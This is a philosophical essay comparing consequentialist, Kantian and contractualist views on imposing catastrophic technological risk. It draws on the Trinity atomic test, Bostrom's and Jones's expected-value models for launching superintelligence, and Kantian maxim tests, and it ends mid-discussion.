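# Do consequentialist, Kantian and contractualist ethics agree about imposing large-scale technological risk?

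## What it means to impose a risk, and what it would mean for moral theories to agree

The ethics of risk deals with acts whose results nobody can foresee for certain, especially acts that put other people in danger. Most of its examples are small, such as a driver on a wet road or a factory upstream of a village. Some technologies raise the same problem on a far larger scale, because a few people can use them to expose everyone else to a chance of catastrophe in the hope of a great benefit. Consequentialist, Kantian and contractualist philosophers start from different ideas about what makes an act wrong, so it is not obvious that they should agree about imposing such risks.

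### The Trinity test

An early case, perhaps the earliest, came up in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the explosion started such reactions and they heated the next layer of air enough to start more, the burning could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, found that ignition was extremely unlikely. The project went on, and the physicists set off the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test.

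Accounts differ on how far they had settled the matter by then. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the fear "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain before the test. According to *Testing the Bomb*, nobody had resolved the question to general satisfaction even in the autumn of 1944, and Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, recalled that "we all put our faith in Bethe". Compton reportedly had a limit in mind for the acceptable risk, but it has been published as both three in a million and one in three million, and Bethe later insisted that the writer who first reported it had misunderstood him. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what risk anyone accepted. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, give a better reason to doubt that the matter was settled. In 1945 nobody had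 measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule ignition out.

In 1946, the year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report. A burning region of air can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the region loses it. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. Lacking measurements, the three deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows and that every fusion releases the largest amount of energy they thought possible. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only 1.6 at the very highest, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. They could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and called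 further work "highly desirable". Experimenters at Oak Ridge did that work in the 1950s and, as Wiescher and Langanke report, found fusion less likely than the three had assumed.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats Trinity as the one striking precedent for the choices that AI companies now face. He quotes the report's last sentence to show that those in charge did not know the atmosphere was safe. That sentence was written a year after the explosion, so it does not quite show what they knew at the time, and the missing measurements are better evidence for his point.

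Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously, but notes that wartime secrecy ruled out outside review and that the people doing the checking badly wanted the bomb to work. He doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for the rest of humanity whether the checking was good enough. He also recalls the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos scientists wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert and got an explosion three times as large as they had predicted. The comparison is imperfect, because the calculations in the 1946 report used the more dangerous assumption at each doubtful step and the Bravo team's did not. Even so, Castle Bravo is a reason not to treat a calculation that gives no chance of disaster as proof that there is none, since the calculation itself may be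 wrong.

### Imposing a risk

To impose a risk is to give other people a chance of harm they did not choose, whether or not the harm occurs. In one ordinary sense of "chance", the Trinity test put nobody at risk of atmospheric ignition, because the air could not burn. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain but runs no risk, because the species has no poison. That sense is of little help in judging decisions. A man who spins the cylinder of a revolver and fires an empty chamber at someone's head has also, strictly, done something that could not have killed. We blame him for the chance of death given the evidence he had, or could have had if he had looked. By that standard the physicists did impose a risk, however small, and the quality of their checking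 becomes part of the moral question.

The revolver case also illustrates the difference between imposing a risk and causing harm. In the version Smith discusses in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, the victim sleeps through it and suffers neither injury nor fright. Yet a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the shooter, a court could rightly punish him, and no amount of amusement would excuse him. Some philosophers answer that exposure to risk is already a harm, because it sets back a person's interests or narrows her freedom. Smith replies that this rewords the problem of everyday risks without solving it.

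Taking a risk oneself differs from imposing one on others. A climber who goes up alone in bad weather gambles with her own life. Often the person who decides shares the danger with others, as the physicists did. Sharing the danger may be a sign of sincerity, but it gives nobody else a choice. Utilitarians, who hold the best-known form of consequentialism, see no moral difference between endangering oneself and endangering another person for the same gain, which the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* counts as a weakness of their theory.

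Imposing a risk also differs from failing to prevent one. A government that will not pay for a telescope to spot asteroids leaves its citizens exposed to a danger it did not create. In the interview that made the ignition story famous, Compton reportedly said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He was weighing a danger he would create against one he would only fail to prevent. Act consequentialists give that difference no weight in itself, but many Kantians and contractualists give it a good deal.

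### Large-scale and unilateral

A risk is large-scale when the harm would strike a great many people, and in the cases that matter most it would strike them together. Suppose each of 100,000 townspeople faces a one-in-100,000 chance of death. If the chances are independent, as they might be with a faint pollutant, the probability that at least one person dies is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63 per cent, and a death toll above five or six is very unlikely. If the risk comes instead from a single explosion that would kill the whole town, almost certainly nobody dies, but there is a one-in-100,000 chance that everyone does. Each person's chance of death is the same in both cases, and so is the average number of deaths, which is one. A theory in which only those two numbers count must therefore treat the cases alike. The most extreme large-scale harm is existential catastrophe, meaning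 human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Distance would not protect people from such a catastrophe. OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US government history, explains that the planners of Trinity chose a flat stretch of desert with safety in mind. But if the test had ignited the atmosphere, no choice of site could have kept the accident local.

A decision is unilateral when one agent or a small group makes it on its own judgement, without the authority of those affected. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but he asks his passengers first. A unilateral act can be small, as with the revolver, and a large-scale act can have some authority behind it, as with a vaccination programme that a parliament has voted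 for. Authority also comes in degrees. The Manhattan Project had the backing of the American government, which answered to American voters but not to people in Brazil or India.

### Why nobody can forbid every risk

The simplest rule, that no one may put others at risk without their agreement, would forbid ordinary life, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Smith points out that a man who makes toast runs some risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. Driving, building and keeping a dog also carry some risk to others, usually a larger one. Banning all these activities would also wrong the people it prevented from living normally. For that reason Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, bases his account on the rights of those who impose risks as well as the rights of those who bear them.

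The obvious alternative is to allow a risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total losses. This rule permits using a toaster, but it also permits far too much. *Risk Ethics* objects that a large enough gain to one person can then always outweigh a loss to another, however little the loser benefits. Defenders of every theory therefore need to explain which risks people may impose and why. They have proposed several criteria, including that the probability of harm is too small to count or that those exposed have given some form of consent.

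For a long time, according to Hansson in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral philosophers judged acts with known results and left decision theorists, who study rational choice, to add the probabilities afterwards. In the case of the sleeper and the revolver, judging only the result makes firing an empty chamber harmless. Multiplying the badness of a death by one-sixth gives a number, but it doesn't explain why a bystander may tackle the shooter but may not tackle the man with the toaster when the stakes shrink. Paralysis can also arise from the long-run effects of what we do. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) note that everyday acts have enormous unforeseeable effects over the long run, some of them bound to be harmful. Anyone who holds that doing harm is especially hard to justify then seems committed to doing as little as possible. They think this is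 a worse problem for non-consequentialists than for consequentialists.

### The three traditions

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts, or of rules, depends only on how good their consequences are. An act consequentialist judges each risky act by whether any alternative offers a better prospect, counting everyone's gains and losses. A rule consequentialist asks which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them, then judges the act by those rules. For example, an act consequentialist may approve of driving through a red light on an empty road at night, while a rule consequentialist would object that many drivers wrongly believe the road is empty. The two views could differ widely about dangerous technologies, because a rule that lets developers take a risk whenever they expect a net gain will also be used by developers who have miscalculated.

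Kantian ethics, which descends from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, mainly requires people to act on principles everyone could will and to treat persons as ends, never merely as means. A Kantian asks whether a risky act rests on such a principle and respects each person it endangers as someone with purposes of her own. Benefits to others can matter to the answer, but a large sum of them is not enough to settle it. Much of what people say about rights against risk draws on this tradition, though one can believe in rights without being a Kantian.

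According to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person can object to a principle only on her own behalf. A contractualist weighs her complaint (her reason for objecting, measured by the burden the principle places on her) against the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. Contractualists face the problem of paralysis too. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) attempts to defend one version of the view against the charge that it would forbid valuable activities that nearly everyone thinks permissible.

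### What agreement could mean

Suppose a philosopher from each tradition condemns the man who fires at the sleeper for fun. They agree in their verdict but may still disagree in their reasons. The consequentialist might say that a moment's amusement doesn't outweigh a one-in-six chance of death, the Kantian that the man shows contempt for the sleeper, and the contractualist that the sleeper could make an objection nobody could answer.

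In a second version of the case, a rich eccentric holds the only supply of a cure for a fatal disease and will release it, saving a thousand patients, if the man pulls the trigger once. An act consequentialist who finds no better way to get the cure changes her verdict. A Kantian has strong grounds for keeping his, because the man would be using the sleeper as a means of getting the cure. A contractualist may compare the sleeper's one-in-six chance of death with the certain death of any one patient, and decide that the sleeper has the weaker complaint. But if she compares people one at a time, she would reach the same verdict for one patient as for a thousand, whereas the act consequentialist becomes more confident with every patient added, so their verdicts depend on different facts. Agreement in conditions would mean that the theories' verdicts change at the same points whatever one alters,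 whether that is the probability, the size of the benefit, who receives it or whether anybody agreed.

Two theories could agree on the conditions under which imposing a risk is permissible without sharing any reasons, and for practical purposes that would be enough. Agreement only on the verdict in a particular case is much less useful, because it is enough only for a regulator who knows all the facts of that case. If she is unsure of the probability of harm, or expects next year's technology to offer greater potential benefits, she needs to know which facts would change each theory's verdict.

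### The launch case

A simple example makes those conditions easier to find. A single developer has built a system and can launch it on her own authority. It might be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, but the example doesn't depend on how the system works. The 8 billion people alive have an average of 40 years left to live. With probability p, launching the system kills all of them. Otherwise the launch succeeds, in one of two versions of the example.

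| | No launch | Launch succeeds (probability 1 − p) | Launch fails (probability p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one | 40 years each, on average | 60 years for everyone | Everyone dies |
| Version two | 40 years each, on average | 60 years for one person in ten; no change for the rest | Everyone dies |

The 60 years replace the 40 rather than adding to them. In the initial case, the developer knows p, nobody else will launch if she doesn't, and only people now alive are counted. Real decisions rarely meet all these assumptions, and dropping any one of them may change a verdict. She has asked no one's permission, and in version two, 7.2 billion people would face the chance of death with nothing to gain from her success.

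## Expected benefit: how much risk the gains to living people could justify

An act consequentialist can compare launching with not launching by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

### The sum for the launch case

Let the value of an outcome be the number of years that people go on to live, with every year counting equally and immediate death counting as zero. In version one, launching then offers an average of (1 − p) × 60 years, against 40 for doing nothing. The launch has the higher expected value if

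(1 − p) × 60 > 40,

which holds when p is below one third. In version two only one person in ten gains, so the average after a success is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 years. The launch then passes if (1 − p) × 42 > 40, or when p is below about 4.8 per cent.

At p = 2 per cent, the launch passes the expected-value rule in both versions. The expected death toll is 2 per cent of 8 billion, or 160 million people, although the launch will kill either nobody or everyone. In version two, the 800 million who stand to gain can expect 58.8 years instead of 40. The other 7.2 billion can expect 39.2, so each of them loses nearly ten months. The gains total 15 billion years and the losses just under 6 billion, which leaves a net expected gain. Contractualists will ask whether the losers have a complaint that a net gain cannot override.

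### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed calculation of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, and leaves future generations for other work.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with advanced heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as opponents often do. Without surgery, the patient might live for some months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up. The operation could kill him, but success would give him many more years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He argues that doing without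 superintelligence is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

Bostrom is right that people alive today have no safe option, unlike someone who can decline to play Russian roulette. But the heart patient agrees to risk only his own life, and if he dies, the surgeon can do better with the next patient. Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life in a single attempt, and someone else would make the decision. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the comparison left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should make the choice.

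### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, the same figure as in the launch case. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, which is roughly 1,400 years here. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

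His general formula also allows for a change in how good life is. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once then beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
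| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The top left figure is the cut-off for version one of the launch case. The 97.1 per cent figure further down assumes a larger benefit but requires no new moral argument. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because accidents and infections might also decline and more radical techniques could extend life much further. He also told a reader that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

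### Waiting for safety research

Launching now or never are seldom the only options. If research makes the system safer every year, a later launch is less likely to kill everyone, but more people die of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's model one person in forty dies each year before the launch (m₀ = 0.025), and the risk of catastrophe shrinks at a steady rate r. Life expectancy then depends on the years people can expect before the launch, their chance of living to see it, the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. Working out where this total peaks gives a simple rule. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

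(current risk of catastrophe) × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

The left side is large when the system is dangerous and research is quickly making it safer. The right side is the reduction in yearly mortality that people miss out on while they wait.

If the initial risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. From an initial risk of 50 per cent it is 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, the delays are 2.6 and 3.9 years. At an initial risk of 1 per cent, the best date is immediately unless research is extraordinarily fast. Delays are short when research is very quick, because the job is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits go with a high initial risk and fairly slow progress. (For a risk of 95 per cent falling by 1 per cent a year, the published table has 14.3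 years, but a reader noticed that the formula gives 31.4.)

These dates are less precise than they look, because life expectancy changes little around the peak. In the eight-month case, the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. Launching at the best date gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years and an 18.6 per cent chance that everyone dies. Waiting until year five reduces their life expectancy by about 26 years, or 2 per cent, and lowers the risk of extinction to 12 per cent. Even slight concern for something besides the life expectancy of living people, such as the survival of humanity, would therefore justify a much longer wait.

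### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom next drops the assumption that every year of life counts equally. Some decision-makers discount the future, caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today, so most of the 1,400 years add almost nothing to the total. The table gives the best delay when research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

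| What the calculation includes | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The delays change little, and Bostrom stresses that the general pattern is stable. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching is far less stable. A 3 per cent discount lowers it from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, and making life after success twice as good then raises it to 72 per cent. This cut-off therefore depends heavily on whether the date of a benefit matters in itself, which philosophers and economists have long disputed.

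The last row of the table reflects risk aversion over life-years. Ten extra years are probably worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them at once. He therefore values a life of L years at L^(1 − γ), where a larger γ means that extra years lose value faster. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics.

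Someone with γ = 0.26 is still remarkably bold. Leaving discounting aside, she would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Her cut-off in version one of the launch case is 26 per cent instead of 33, and with 1,400 years on offer it is still 93 per cent. Someone with γ = 0.8 would risk no more than 13 per cent to double her remaining years, and her cut-offs would be 8 per cent in version one and 51 per cent for the 1,400 years. Bostrom's conclusion that even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the picture holds only for the range of γ he considers.

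### Pausing late, and other ways to live longer

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, since researchers can then study it directly and perhaps use it to help them. In one scenario they cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. If the system is ready today with a risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If it is ten years away by default but could be built sooner, and the risk today is 20 per cent, the best plan is to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying depends on the burst of progress once the system exists. He gives reasons for expecting one, but the rates are assumptions.

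He also considers a developer who doesn't know the initial risk but can run tests. Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, this developer should launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. Testing lowers the average risk at launch in some of his scenarios, but in one it raises that risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because good results justify launching two years sooner on average.

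Any medical advance that extended life without superintelligence would reduce what people lose by waiting. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if ordinary mortality drops to the level that superintelligence would have brought, and to almost 34 years if the discount rate is also halved. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, although he models the pace of safety research at length. The criticism is fair because the comparison with surgery assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

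### Old and young, poor and well-off

These results are all averages over the whole population. In version one of the launch case, everyone has 60 years left if the launch succeeds, so a 75-year-old with ten years left would gain from the launch at any risk below 83 per cent. For a 30-year-old with 50 years left, the limit is 17 per cent, and a child who expects to live more than 60 more years should reject the launch at any level of risk. When the risk is below the one-third cut-off, the gains to the old outweigh the losses to the young.

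Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He writes that people who are old, sick or poor should, in their own interest, generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds. The best date also becomes earlier under prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Poor countries have younger populations, but he argues that this does not make up for their people's shorter lives.

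When to launch depends on who counts as worse off. If it is those with the fewest years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If it is those who have lived the fewest years so far, the extra weight goes to the young. Bostrom rejects this second measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they are treated, and a single dose that would keep one of them alive until 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

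Bostrom gives more space to the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and extra years add little. If so, the best date for superintelligence would be much later, because the young could lose most of a normal life and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom thinks the idea is appealing because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value being alive, but the patients were considering only the next twelve months, so it is weak evidence about the value of living past 800.

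### When the benefit is wealth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from a different benefit, faster economic growth. In his simplest model, running advanced AI for T years multiplies each person's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Society chooses T. One more year is worth the danger as long as

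δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the average American v is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. As people get richer v rises, because they have more to lose and need the extra money less.

Jones assumes growth of 10 per cent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, and a risk of 1 per cent a year, which he says he made up. On these numbers, society should keep going until v reaches 10. How much growth that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. He too represents this by a parameter γ, but here it applies to money instead of years. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however rich people become.

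| γ | Consumption multiplied by | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it is best to stop immediately for all three values of γ, since 2 per cent of 6 is already more than 10 per cent. A difference of one percentage point, well within the range of expert disagreement, therefore reduces the recommended period of rapid growth from 40 years to zero.

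Because of the ceiling, even unlimited wealth cannot justify much risk. With γ = 2, an average American's life today scores 6 on a scale whose maximum is 7, so a machine that immediately offered infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most one in seven. With γ = 3, the limit is one in thirteen. Poorer people have more to gain from money, so Jones expects them to be more willing to take the risk. In his model with γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the average American would shut the AI down, but an American with half the average consumption would want to run it for a while.

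Jones finds an exception when AI also cures diseases and lowers mortality. Large existential risks can then be acceptable even with a high γ, because longer lives are "in the same units" as the lives at stake. The expected-value case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on the prediction that superintelligence would greatly extend human life. If it only made people rich, the acceptable risk would probably be a few per cent or less.

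A launch that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than spending money on safety first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He supposes that money could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, even without counting future generations. His guesses about how well the money would work are very rough, but in most of his simulations the best level is still at least 1 per cent. A consequentialist developer who skipped worthwhile precautions would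 therefore act wrongly even if p were well below the cut-off.

### Objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He is dismayed that a philosopher who did so much to draw attention to future generations leaves them out. He also objects that most of the analysis counts well-being and ignores what people want. He suggests that an ordinary person would not accept a 95 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse, or even a 1 per cent chance, in return for living to 1,000. Häggström also regards consent as essential, and Bostrom writes nothing about it.

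Häggström cites no survey for his guess about ordinary people, though it seems reasonable. In any case, a consequentialist can accept the point about wants, because many consequentialists hold that getting what they want is good for people. Bostrom does consider how much people care about one another. Grandparents who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for their grandchildren's sake, but the young also care about the old, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. That may well be true among the living, but many living people also want humanity to continue after them, and that wish counts even on a person-affecting view. Bostrom told a reader that he had left it for a separate analysis of existential risk.

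Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. On this account, Bostrom can answer objections to his recommendations by saying that they are only what follows from one moral perspective. In reply to similar complaints online, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture and so worth examining separately. Bostrom also states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström's most alarming example, an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk, comes from the version with no discounting and no progress in safety research. With a 3 per cent discount and still no progress, the answer at a 95 per cent risk is never to launch.

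Another critic, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so this launch passes the same test. But it would kill 7.76 billion people so that 240 million could live much longer, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

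Bostrom answered that his first model was meant to show only that life expectancy goes up at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The model leaves out the distribution of benefits and the diminishing value of extra years, so he built others. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

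The distinction between life expectancy and acceptability is correct, and it rules out the crudest reading of the 97 per cent figure. But Bostrom invited that reading by titling his tables "Acceptable AI-risk". Diminishing value doesn't help him much either. With γ = 0.26 the cut-off is still 93 per cent, so a lottery that killed 92 per cent of humanity would count as acceptable. To reject that lottery, a consequentialist has to count the inequality between the dead and the survivors as bad in itself, or stop judging the launch by adding up what each person can expect.

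The same critic objected that the launch could be postponed for ever. Suppose the best plan today is to wait three years. Next year the people then alive will again have 40 years left on average, so the best delay will again be three years, and the launch will never come. This objection to the basic model is mistaken, because the risk will have fallen in the meantime. If research halves a 20 per cent risk every year, the best delay is 2.6 years today and 1.6 years a year from now. The launch would be postponed for ever only if the hoped-for progress kept failing to happen, and in that case postponing it would not obviously be a mistake.

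Bostrom himself describes two ways postponement could become endless. People often give much more weight to immediate dangers than to slightly later ones, so they may postpone again each time the date arrives. The people in charge may also always be neither very old nor very sick, and each new cohort will have its own reasons to wait a few decades. He expects competition to prevent this in practice, and worries more about a single dominant actor, which is the developer's position in the launch case.

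### What changes the verdict

Whether consequentialism favours launching depends on a cut-off for p, which varies greatly with the other inputs. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the original example.

| Assumption | Version one: launch if p is below | Version two: launch if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33% | 4.8% |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 26% | 3.4% |
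| 3% yearly discount | 15% | 1.8% |
| Failure is as bad as 40 years of ordinary life are good | 20% | 2.4% |
| Life is twice as good for those who gain | 67% | 17% |
| Those who gain live 1,400 years | 97% | 77% |

The fourth row is for readers who, like some of Bostrom's critics, fear that a failed launch could leave people worse off than dead. At p = 2 per cent, the launch passes every test in version one, but in version two, where nine people in ten gain nothing, a 3 per cent discount is enough to change that result. Including future generations could greatly lower every figure, while a rival about to launch a worse system might raise them.

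The verdict also depends on the developer's alternatives. On Bostrom's timing rule, if research would cut the risk by more than about a third each year, she should wait even in version one with a 2 per cent risk. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is about nine months. A consequentialist would then condemn a launch today, even though it would be better than never launching, because a safer launch next year would be better than either.

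## Respect for persons: whether risking people's lives treats them merely as means

Consequentialists judge a launch by its likely effects on people's lives. Kantians also consider why the developer is launching and what her reasons imply about the people she endangers. They can therefore judge two developers differently even if both launch identical systems at the same risk.

### Kant's two formulas

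Kant derived all moral duties from one principle, the categorical imperative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he thought it bound every rational agent, whatever she wanted. He stated it in several versions, two of which bear on risk.

The formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person actually acts on. *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (Kleingeld, 2020) describes it as a general premise of the person's practical reasoning. Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and plans to borrow it by promising a repayment he knows he will never make. If everyone in need did the same, lenders would stop believing such promises and the plan would fail. Other maxims, such as never helping anyone, fail for a different reason. A world in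 which nobody ever helps anybody is possible, but a person who will sometimes need help cannot consistently will it.

Kant's formula of humanity requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By "humanity" he means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set one's own ends. He doesn't object to using people as means, as when a homeowner uses a mason to get a house and the mason uses the homeowner to earn money. He objects to using someone *merely* as a means, and philosophers disagree about what "merely" adds.

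Kant also contrasts dignity with price. In a passage that McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, he says that things that meet general needs have a market price, while things that merely suit a taste have a "fancy price". Anything with a price can be replaced by something equivalent. A person has dignity, which means that nothing of equal value could make up for her loss.

### Three maxims about risk

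The first maxim to consider is "I will drive, carefully, when driving is convenient." If everyone acted on it, some people would die in accidents, as they do now, but driving would still get people where they wanted to go. Anyone with purposes of her own needs to get around. She can consistently accept a slight danger from other careful drivers who accept the same danger from her, so the maxim passes.

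The maxim "I will expose everyone to a chance of death when I can profit from it" cannot be universalised. Suppose that everyone able to build a profitable system launched it at a 2 per cent risk of killing everybody. After 35 independent launches, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Driving continues despite road deaths, but a single failed launch would end every human practice, including launching for profit, because no customers would be left. Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, also argues that anyone whose projects reach into the future is committed to staying alive and able to act. A developer cannot easily give up that commitment, so she can hardly will that strangers risk her life whenever they can profit from it.

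The hardest of the three maxims to judge is "I will expose everyone to a chance of death in order to save many." If an asteroid had an even chance of ending human life, and a device would certainly deflect it but had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, a person committed to staying alive could will that anyone able to use the device should do so. But the maxim as worded also covers people who only believe that they will save many, and 35 sincere benefactors who each impose a 2 per cent risk are as dangerous as 35 profiteers who do the same. The maxim is much easier to will if it also requires that the danger be greater without the act, that others have checked the odds, and that no safer way exists.

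### Which description is the maxim

Since those conditions change the result, the test is only as reliable as the description of the act. A developer might truthfully describe her act as bringing out a new medicine, launching a system that has passed its tests, or gambling with 8 billion lives for a bonus. She could also restrict her maxim to one named system on one date, in which case nobody else would ever have occasion to act on it and making it universal would change nothing.

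Kantians reply that a maxim is the principle that really moves the agent, however she describes it. If the developer would cancel the launch on learning that it would save lives but lose money, then her maxim includes profit rather than medicine. This reply deals well with insincerity, but less well with thoughtlessness. Hughes points out that a factory manager could plan his production without thinking about pollution, and then the risk to the neighbours would not be part of his maxim. By the same reasoning, a developer who never considered p would have a more innocent maxim than one who had estimated it and worried about it.

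The natural remedy is to treat carelessness as its own maxim, such as "I will launch without finding out whom it might kill", which nobody could will as a universal law. This seems right, but it relies on a standard for how much a careful person should find out, which the formula of universal law does not supply.

### Whether the developer uses the people she endangers

On Kleingeld's account, an agent uses another person only if, in the agent's own reasoning, that person serves to bring about the agent's ends. By that standard, the developer does not use the 8 billion people she endangers, because her system would work just as well if they could all shelter on Mars for the day. By contrast, the man who fires at the sleeper to obtain the eccentric's cure can get it only if somebody is in front of the gun.

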